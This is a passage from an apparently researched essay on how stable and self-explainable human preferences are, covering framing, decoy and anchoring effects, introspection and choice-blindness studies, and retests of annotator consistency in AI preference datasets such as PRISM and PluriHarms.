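Changing the wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between the same programmes, described by the number of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% of the first group and 22% of the second. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

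The effect has replicated well, although it was about half its original size in Many Labs, a 2014 project that repeated classic experiments with 36 groups of participants. Researchers also disagree about whether the two descriptions mean the same thing, since a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200", but Chick, Reyna and Corbin still found it in 2016 after removing the ambiguity.

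Adding an option that hardly anyone wants can change which of the other options people choose. Suppose a diner is deciding between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a three-star one five minutes away. A four-star restaurant 35 minutes away is worse than the five-star one in both respects, so adding it should make no difference. But Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that a decoy of this kind drew people towards the option that beat it. Later results are mixed. Frederick, Lee and Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect appeared when numbers described the options but usually vanished when people saw pictures or experienced the options directly. In the same year, Yang and Lynn found it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts.

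Decoys could affect AI training when annotators see several responses at once, as the InstructGPT contractors and PRISM participants did. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing one response over another depend only on the scores of those two responses, so a third response on the screen should not change those odds.

Anchoring experiments show that an arbitrary number can affect how much people offer for products, even when they rank those products sensibly. In a 2003 paper, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price. The students said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. Those in the top fifth by digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.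 But nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

This experiment has replicated less well than framing. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found little anchoring in similar tests in 2012. In 2014, Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, which asked how much people would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that chance could explain. Anchors may still influence prices, but the large original figures are not a reliable estimate of how much.

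### What would happen if the question came again?

Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. They build an answer from whatever seems relevant, which depends partly on how they are asked. John Zaller's 1992 theory of political opinion describes a similar process. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, people hold many, sometimes conflicting considerations about an issue, and base their answers on those that come to mind.

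Philip Converse's non-attitudes are a more extreme case. In 1964 he analysed a survey that had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers from 1956 predicted their 1960 answers about as well as those from 1958 did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the 1956 answers should have been worse predictors. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest answered almost at random.

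The theories make different predictions about a second answer:

| | Same question again | Same options in a new frame |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference with noise | Varies around one favourite | Same favourite on average |
| Constructed preference | Often the same, if the cues are the same | Shifts in a predictable direction |
| Sampled considerations | Varies with what comes to mind | Shifts towards what the frame brings to mind |
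| Non-attitude | Close to chance | No lasting favourite; may follow cues such as order |
| Discovered preference | Steadier with practice and feedback | Differences shrink with practice |

Repeating a question in the same form can't show whether a person answers from whichever consideration comes to mind or has a fixed preference and sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose 70% of the considerations in a person's mind favour option A, and they answer each time from one drawn at random. They will pick A 70% of the time and, if asked twice, give the same answer both times 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who always prefers A but picks the other option by mistake 30% of the time will produce the same pattern of answers.

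Giving people longer to think may help distinguish answers sampled from several considerations from a fixed preference with occasional slips. If a person draws three considerations and goes with the majority, they pick A 78% of the time and repeat their answer 66% of the time. But more thought might also reduce slips. A better test is to bring particular considerations to mind before asking, which should move a sampled answer in a predictable direction but not a fixed preference.

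### The case for discovered preferences

People with stable preferences can also give unstable answers. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the randomness in the survey data Converse had used could come from people with stable opinions answering vague questions. Someone with a moderate view might choose "agree" one year and "not sure" the next because neither fits well.

Plott proposed in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need to discover them through practice. In an unfamiliar task, people answer impulsively and are easily swayed. With incentives, repetition and feedback, they learn what they want and their choices become stable. On this view, experiments that ask people to price strange bets once, without feedback, measure beginners' mistakes.

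John List tested whether trading experience weakens people's tendency to keep what they are given. At a market for sports memorabilia, he gave people one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people's tastes did not depend on which item they received, about half should have swapped. List reported in 2003 that about 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only about 23% of ordinary visitors. People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers, so this comparison alone doesn't show that experience caused the difference. In a smaller study published in 2011, List encouraged randomly chosen people to trade more and found that the experience made them more willing to swap.

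Practice can reduce preference reversals too. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied choices and prices in market and non-market settings, with repetition and feedback. After several rounds of an auction, the usual excess of reversals in one direction largely disappeared. Collins and James (2015) credit this work with reducing an effect that had persisted despite Grether and Plott's earlier changes of method.

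But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions moved towards the previous round's price, although that price gave no information about the bidders' own tastes. Bids can therefore become more alike and more orderly without anyone discovering a preference. Annotation also largely lacks the conditions Plott described. A gambler finds out what a bet pays and a trader has to live with the purchase, but an annotator who picks a response to someone else's request usually never learns whether it helped.

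### Telling a noisy preference from a constructed one

To tell whether answers depend on the way of asking or are just noisy, a researcher has to repeat each method before comparing them. The repeats show how much answers vary when the method stays the same. If answers differ no more between methods than within each method, noise around a fixed preference is enough to explain the differences. Noise alone can't explain a result like that of Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, where each method gave steady answers but the methods disagreed in a consistent direction.

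People could still have fixed preferences if one method distorted everyone's answers in the same way. For example, they might all exaggerate when pricing long shots. Then the people whose choices put the highest value on a long shot should also give it the highest price. Loomes and Pogrebna found a correlation of only 0.17 between the values from choices and from the slider for the same long shot, but 0.92 between the slider values for two different long shots. Noise in the values inferred from choices could explain some of this gap, but the slider values were clearly consistent with each other in a way that had little to do with the choices. Loomes and Pogrebna declined to call either set of answers the true preference.

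A researcher could also test whether practice uncovers existing preferences or creates them by training one group to choose between bets and another to price them. Both groups would see every bet played out, so that they learn what it pays, but neither would see other people's prices. Both would then choose between and price a new set of bets. If practice uncovers existing preferences, reversals should become less common and the two groups should rank the new bets similarly. If practice creates preferences, each group should rank the new bets in the way its training encouraged.

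## Can people report why they chose?

The student who priced the long shot at 550 points could say how he reached that figure, and his explanation fits the price. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are often wrong about how they made a choice, and that even their correct explanations don't come from remembering how they decided. In their view, people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by thinking of a plausible cause.

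### Four identical pairs of stockings

In what looked like a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone said no, and most looked worried by the question.

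In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as "Tide" for the detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Some of these reasons may have been right. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without memorising the pair, they make up about half of those who said it, but nobody can tell which students they were.

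Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged other weaknesses. The position of the stockings may have been only one cause among several, and participants may have denied its influence to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson had also picked situations in which they expected participants to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own guesses about those influences were no better than the participants' reports.

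Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested the theory more directly. Women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor and rated her intelligence, likeability, sympathy for clients and flexibility. Five facts about the applicant varied from reader to reader, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. The women then reported how each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings.

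For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. For the other three ratings, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects (correlations of −0.31 to 0.14), and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what affects people's opinions, which happen to be accurate for intelligence. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

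Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller challenged this conclusion in 1978. They argued that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate, and when they reanalyzed the job-application experiment, they found evidence that readers did know something about how they had judged. The experiment also measured only the average effect of each fact. If the spilled coffee made one reader like the applicant less and another like the applicant more, both could report this correctly and still appear wrong, because the two effects could cancel out in the average.

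*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with the next, from left to right, and keeps the later one unless it seems worse. This habit would favour the pair on the right, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected something like it. The shopper could truthfully describe comparing the weave of each pair and still sincerely deny that position mattered.

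### Swapped photographs

The effect of position showed up only in the totals, so nobody could prove that any particular shopper had given a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After three of these choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

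Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). They detected at most 26% of swaps, including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. They detected somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose, but swaps between faces that looked less alike were no easier to detect. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps choice blindness.

The reasons people gave for swapped photographs were as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for ordinary choices. Some were certainly false, such as when participants who had picked a blonde praised the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn face, so they must have been thinking of the woman they had picked. Johansson and colleagues count these as truthful reports, which seems generous. Mentioning the smile shows that a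 person remembers the face, but not that the smile decided the choice.

Johansson and colleagues also raise the possibility that people routinely invent reasons for their ordinary choices, but their experiment can't establish this. People may have to make up a reason when they have just been given false information about what they chose, but remember their real reasons otherwise.

Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples after people had chosen between two tastes or two smells, and people detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the samples were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they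 thought psychologists had often cited but not built on.

### Did people miss the swaps or keep quiet?

A person can notice a swap without mentioning it, perhaps out of politeness or because they think they made a mistake. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. But in a later experiment, reported in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), only about 10% of 87 adolescents objected during the task, while more than half said afterwards that they had noticed something. Some of them may have claimed this only because the researchers asked.

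In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped, without relying only on what they said. Across two experiments, 64 people chose between pictures on a computer. One group saw colour photographs, and a later group saw women's faces. In eight of 30 trials, the computer showed the rejected picture in place of the chosen one for five seconds before the participant had to explain the choice. An eye tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not participants reported the swaps. When the researchers asked afterwards, participants also identified swaps that they had not mentioned at the time.

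Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. The later identifications support this claim for some swaps, but the pupil measurements are weaker evidence, because a pupil may react to something unexpected before the person is aware of it. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided pupil data on swaps they never reported. The swaps were also more frequent than in the 2005 experiment, and nobody used a card trick to hide them. The results therefore show that some silent participants knew what had happened, but not how many of the 2005 participants did.

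Even if many participants knew, they still gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. They remembered their choices better than the 2005 results suggest, but a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the person made the choice, let alone that they made it for that reason.

### Moral judgements without reasons

Sometimes people admit that they have no reason. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told people a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, and neither is harmed. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley et al., 2019) reports that most participants condemned the siblings and at first gave reasons based on harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, most still insisted that it was wrong.

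Haidt and his co-authors called this moral dumbfounding and defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". In their study, 23 people said at some point that they thought the siblings were wrong but couldn't explain why. Only two said anything similar about a man who steals a drug to save his wife. The study was small, and *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), a doctoral thesis, points out that it was the only direct evidence for the effect.

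The participants may have had a reason that the interviewer refused to accept. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, found that people tended not to believe that the siblings had come to no harm. Stanley et al. found that people judged such acts more harshly the more likely they thought harm had been, even though none had occurred. The risk of harm is an ordinary reason to condemn an act, and most people condemn drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely.

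Dumbfounding also concerns whether people can justify a judgement, which is different from whether they know what led to it. Someone who says "It just disgusts me" gives a poor argument against what Julie and Mark did, but may be accurately reporting why they condemned it.

### One hundred choices and nine attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across their five studies, 723 people made choices and 421 observed someone else's. In two studies, participants chose between imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked.

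Each participant made 100 choices between two options. A table compared the options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not warn them that they would have to report this later. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, ticked the ones that had mattered and named the most important.

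The researchers then estimated each person's nine decision weights from their choices and calculated how well these correlated with the nine weights the person had reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell exactly in step.

| Average correlation | All participants | Without people who used one attribute | Top three attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
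| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

About half of the people choosing homes, and 15% of those choosing films, used only one attribute, so they could score almost perfectly by naming it. The second column of figures leaves these people out, and the averages are only slightly lower. Participants could also score well by knowing which attributes they ignored. The last column accounts for this, and shows that they could still tell their more important attributes apart, though less well for films.

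People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 40% seemed to weigh attributes by degree and add up the results. The rest used shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to everything they cared about, or noting which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

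Participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. They also took many other tests, including questionnaires about how much insight they thought they had into themselves, but none reliably predicted their accuracy. People who consider themselves introspective are therefore no more reliable at explaining their choices.

Morris and colleagues also described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists underestimated the correlation, predicting 0.44 on average. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But they predicted almost exactly how many people would report their shortcuts correctly.

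### Introspection or inference?

People can accurately report why they chose without introspection, meaning direct awareness of their own thinking. Someone choosing between homes who reports that size mattered most could have been aware of weighing it at the time. They could also have noticed afterwards that they kept taking the larger home, or assumed that everyone wants space. An observer could make either of these last two inferences.

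Morris and colleagues therefore paired each of the 421 observers with one of the original participants. The observer saw all 100 of that person's choices and then reported how the person had made them, with a cash bonus for accuracy. The original participants were more accurate, even though they had received no such bonus. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films, so the observers averaged roughly 0.63 and 0.32.

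This is evidence of self-awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's own standard. The comparison is also tougher than the one in the job-application experiment, where the outsiders had only a short description. But people know more about themselves than an observer can learn from 100 choices. Someone who remembers being miserable in a tiny flat might infer from that memory that size had mattered. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they watched. The researchers accept that this doesn't rule out inference.

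Some participants may also have settled on a rule early, such as "avoid traffic", and remembered it. A report of that rule would be accurate and useful, and it would be consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's view. They accepted that people know their intentions and what they are paying attention to, but denied that people can observe how a decision comes about.

### Parents choosing schools

In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar task. In one of their four experiments, 202 parents of teenagers made 14 choices, each between three imaginary high schools. A table compared the schools on seven attributes, including graduation rate, test results and other parents' ratings.

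The paper compares three kinds of weight:

- Revealed attribute weights (RAWs) are estimates from the parents' choices, and so are decision weights.
- Stated attribute weights (SAWs) are the percentages of their decisions that parents said had depended on each attribute.
- Attribute importance ratings (AIRs) are ratings from 1 to 9 of how important each attribute was to the parent.

The importance ratings correlated with the decision weights at only 0.39 on average, but a parent who rates safety or test scores as important is not necessarily describing the choices they have just made. The percentages, which parents gave specifically to describe those choices, correlated more strongly, at 0.54. Neither measure is a stated priority in the strict sense, because parents gave both after choosing.

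Cash and Oppenheimer also predicted which school each parent would choose, once from the percentages and once from the decision weights. The two predictions differed in 16.41% of 2,828 choices, whereas unrelated guesses among three schools would differ about 67% of the time. The 16.41% figure compares two predictions and doesn't measure how often parents picked the wrong school, because nobody knows which school would have suited each family best.

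The correlation of 0.54 also looks better when compared with a realistic maximum. The researchers simulated parents who followed the stated percentages exactly, and estimated their decision weights from 14 choices in the same way. The correlation was only 0.77, because 14 choices are too few to estimate the weights precisely. The real parents' correlation was still well below this.

### Why the results differ

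Morris and colleagues correlated reported and real weights across attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated them across people, one attribute at a time. Suppose one parent's decision weights on graduation rate, test results and parents' ratings are 50, 30 and 20, another's are 40, 35 and 25, and each parent reports the other's weights. Within each parent, the reported and real weights correlate at 0.93, because both parents have the order right. But on every attribute, the parent who gave it more weight reports giving it less, so the correlation across parents is −1. People can score well on the within-person measure by knowing what most people care about, which is why Morris and colleagues needed the observers.

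People's choices may also be less steady than their reports. In Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, 239 people chose between imaginary homes in two sessions a day or two apart. Their stated percentages correlated at 0.76 between the sessions, while the decision weights inferred from their choices correlated at 0.47. When simulated participants kept to their first-session preferences, the decision weights correlated at 0.75, so the real participants' inconsistency seems to explain much of the difference.

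The percentages people gave in the first session predicted 81.5% of their choices in the second, while the decision weights fitted to their first-session choices predicted 83.6%. If people's reports predict their later choices nearly as well as their earlier choices do, a moderate correlation between reports and choices isn't good evidence that people don't know what matters to them.

Cash and Oppenheimer argue that tasks with 100 or more choices tire people and push them towards simple rules, which are easier to report. This may have helped the participants in Morris and colleagues' studies, many of whom used a single attribute. It can't be the whole explanation, because those who used several attributes were nearly as accurate. The instruction to pay attention to how they were choosing may also have helped. Nisbett and Wilson had explicitly left open whether such an instruction would make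 people more accurate.

The contrast with the stocking experiment is easier to explain. In both weight studies, participants saw every attribute in a table while choosing, and the researchers named the attributes again when asking for reports, so participants only had to say how much each had mattered. The people choosing stockings had to identify the cause themselves, and even when the interviewer suggested it, it didn't sound like a reason to think one pair was better made. Morris and colleagues agree that people may be less aware of influences that nobody lists for them.

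People may under-report an influence that seems an unlikely reason, even when it is listed for them. In another of the school experiments, some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from an unfamiliar ratings website. Their choices implied an average weight of 12–17% on the grade, depending on the group, but they reported only 6–12%. They may not have realised how much the grade swayed them. The method may also exaggerate the gap, because random variation in choices usually gives even an ignored attribute some weight.

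People can report their weights accurately and still miss other causes of the same choice. A participant might correctly report caring twice as much about a home's size as about its kitchen, without knowing that they also tend to pick whichever home is on the left. Morris and colleagues shuffled the positions and excluded people who chose one side more than 80% of the time, so their results provide little evidence about whether people notice this kind of influence. People who know their weights may also fail to remember which of two homes they picked, and the swapped photographs tested that kind of memory.

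Annotators usually choose under conditions closer to those of the stocking experiment. They compare two chatbot responses without a table of attributes, and few people would think of the order of the responses as a reason for preferring one. PRISM's participants rated a list of seven possible reasons, but only after they had chosen.

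## Do annotators give the same judgement twice?

The simplest way to find out whether a choice reflects a lasting preference is to ask the same person the same question again. Developers rarely do this, because they would pay as much for a repeated answer as for a new one. Most of the evidence comes from a few small studies, and the most thorough retests concern choices about kidney transplants rather than chatbots.

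### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, the patients could differ in years of life they would gain, time on the waiting list, number of dependent elderly relatives, hours they could work afterwards and weight. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, and the researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features. They analysed responses from the 52 of 82 recruits who had answered at least half of the questions. The smaller experiment had 19 people and showed each repeated pair once per session.

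On the three easy pairs in the larger experiment, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people almost never changed their minds. On the three controversial pairs, people departed from their own usual choice in 12–14% of answers on average. The figure for the one controversial pair in the smaller experiment was 10%, and the paper's abstract gives an overall range of 10–18%. In the larger experiment, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

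These percentages are lower than the chance that two answers will differ. Boerstler and colleagues measured how often each person chose the patient they chose most often, so nobody could score below 50%. Someone who made 20 choices by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

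Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. A pop-up asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice (on one pair, 13.7 seconds against 9.1). The amount of information wasn't decisive either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five features.

People changed their answers more often in close calls. The researchers estimated each person's decision weights and used them to score both patients. On controversial pairs, answers were steadier when the gap between the scores was wider (a correlation of 0.43). This makes it harder to learn how a person weighs one consideration against another, because close calls are the most informative choices as well as the least stable. Some people may also have been indifferent between the two patients, so they could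 give different answers without changing their minds.

### Moral change or noise?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) was a larger follow-up with eight features and up to five sessions. The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people were probably more diligent than most, but they still departed from their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. Choices between closely matched options were again less stable, and this time the researchers estimated the decision weights only from pairs they did not repeat.

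Someone who changes an answer may have thought further and reached a new view, or may just be tired. The time between sessions offers one clue. If answers vary at random around a fixed preference, sessions two weeks apart should be as similar as sessions a day apart, whereas if preferences drift, similarity should fall with time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session's answers and checked how often the models from one person's sessions made the same predictions. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Some people's preferences probably drifted, but time explains little of the variation.

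The researchers then split participants at the median on how steady their answers to the repeated pairs were, and on how similar their models were from session to session. This labels about half of them "unstable" on each measure, however stable people are overall. The 147 people who were stable on both measures gradually relied on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could be mental fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or people working out what matters to them, which a developer should respect.

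The 153 people who were unstable on both measures showed large shifts in their decision weights. The researchers measured these shifts by adding up the squared changes from one session to the next, so the total can never go down, and random error in the estimates would make it grow even if people's values stayed the same. The prediction tests are better evidence of drift. In three of four tests, models fitted to one session of these people's answers became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict, whereas pure noise would have kept the error rate level.

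Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell moral change from noise. But reasons may not be enough, because the people who received swapped photographs gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. An annotator who gave a different answer by mistake could presumably justify it just as fluently.

### The same chatbot responses three days later

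*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested ten people on pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, only one answer used personal information about them. They could not see their earlier choices, and their judgements agreed 68% of the time. The table splits this agreement by the strength of the first preference.

| First judgement | Favoured the same answer again |
|---|---|
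| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, and the actual range is wider because the comparisons came from only ten people. The difference between strong and weak preferences could also be chance, although it fits the kidney results. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as having changed, so not every change was a reversal.

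Even so, 68% is low given that the participants knew what they had wanted from each question and the researchers had selected pairs of answers that differed substantially. An annotator who judges answers to a stranger's request knows less about what that person wanted. The researchers responded by using only the "much better" judgements to test their reward model.

### Searching old data for repeats

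Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were, with identical texts scoring 1. They paired similar prompts rated by the same person, requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired scores.

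By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) count as inconsistent, but many of those in each dataset are not real inconsistencies.

In PRISM, the search matched prompts, but participants were scoring responses. The appendix shows that 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. In the other 70, a person gave different scores to different responses, which is what PRISM asked people to do.

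In PluriHarms, the 673 cases come from seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered only three pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for schoolchildren's personal details as well as their grades. The percentages in the appendix imply that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt the researchers also considered more harmful. On the three equivalent pairs, people's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

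Even prompts treated as equivalent may differ in meaning. Two of them ask how to push a nuclear reactor beyond its safety limits, but one mentions "ignoring alarms" and the other mentions suppressing automatic shutdown. One annotator rated them 100 and 0, which Ghafouri and colleagues present as a clear case of wording changing the judgement. But the average ratings also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. Annotators may have thought one request really was more dangerous, or the wording may have swayed many of them in the same direction.

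Two prompts about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average rating (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of annotators gave them scores more than 30 points apart. These differences went in both directions and cancelled out, so a shared reaction to the wording can't explain them. But nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell whether the differences came from the change in wording or from rating on a different occasion.

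### Why the typical annotator looks worse than the average

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and they call inconsistency "a routine feature" of how people rate similar prompts. This median is surprisingly high given that only 19.9% of all pairs were inconsistent, but the two figures can both be correct if annotators with many pairs were more consistent than those with few. For example, if one person has eight consistent pairs and two others have one inconsistent pair each, the overall inconsistency rate is 20% and the median person's rate is 100%.

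The appendix suggests a simpler explanation. To check their method, the researchers used a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median appears to come from this pool. Most of these pairs are probably different chatbots' answers to the same prompt, since four answers to each of PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts would alone make about 48,000 pairs. If so, the 56.4% mainly measures how often people see a difference between two answers, and it doesn't show that the typical annotator contradicts themselves half the time.

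### Four types of response

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all the same. This left 44 cases, with scores 35 points apart on average. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
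| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers picked only inconsistent cases, so these percentages don't describe annotations in general. A person who gave a reply 80 points twice could not appear in the table. Estimating how often PRISM participants changed their scores would require the total number of identical repeats, including those where the score stayed the same.

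The labels also depend on the researchers' view of the content. They called a case a non-attitude largely when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about it. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges got this label, which nearly follows from the definition. The researchers acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

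Some of the people who gave these scores may have had a clear opinion. PRISM participants often scored a response alongside up to three others, so a plain "How can I help you today?" might look perfect next to a garbled reply and poor next to a warmer one. Those scores would reflect a sensible comparison, but they could not serve as fixed measures of quality.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

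The most practically important result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency differently for this analysis. They used AI models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, then divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of prompts.

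This measure does not use repeated questions. Someone who rates every privacy prompt at 90 looks perfectly consistent, while someone who rates a mild privacy prompt at 20 and a serious one at 90 looks inconsistent, even though the second person may be better at telling mild prompts from serious ones.

To see how annotators' consistency affects verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The appendix doesn't show how these counts produce 18.6%. That figure would fit either 17 flips among about 91 prompts or all 28 among about 150. Drawing from a random half would also flip some close verdicts, so the counts mean little without that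 comparison.

The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency rather than only adding random noise.

The top of the rating scale may explain part of this. Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts in a theme at 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A stricter annotator sees the same differences but would rate each prompt 40 points higher. Because the scale stops at 100, the stricter ratings are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. Their variance is 64, compared with 200 for the lenient annotator, although both people are equally steady. Dividing by each person's overall variation corrects for this only if the ceiling reduces the variation in their other ratings by the same proportion. It won't if a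 strict annotator gives 100 to everything in the harmful themes and close to 0 to everything in the harmless ones. Researchers could test whether lenient people really are less steady by asking people to rate the same prompts again and comparing strict and lenient annotators on prompts that both place mid-scale.

### Inattention, richer models and other replies

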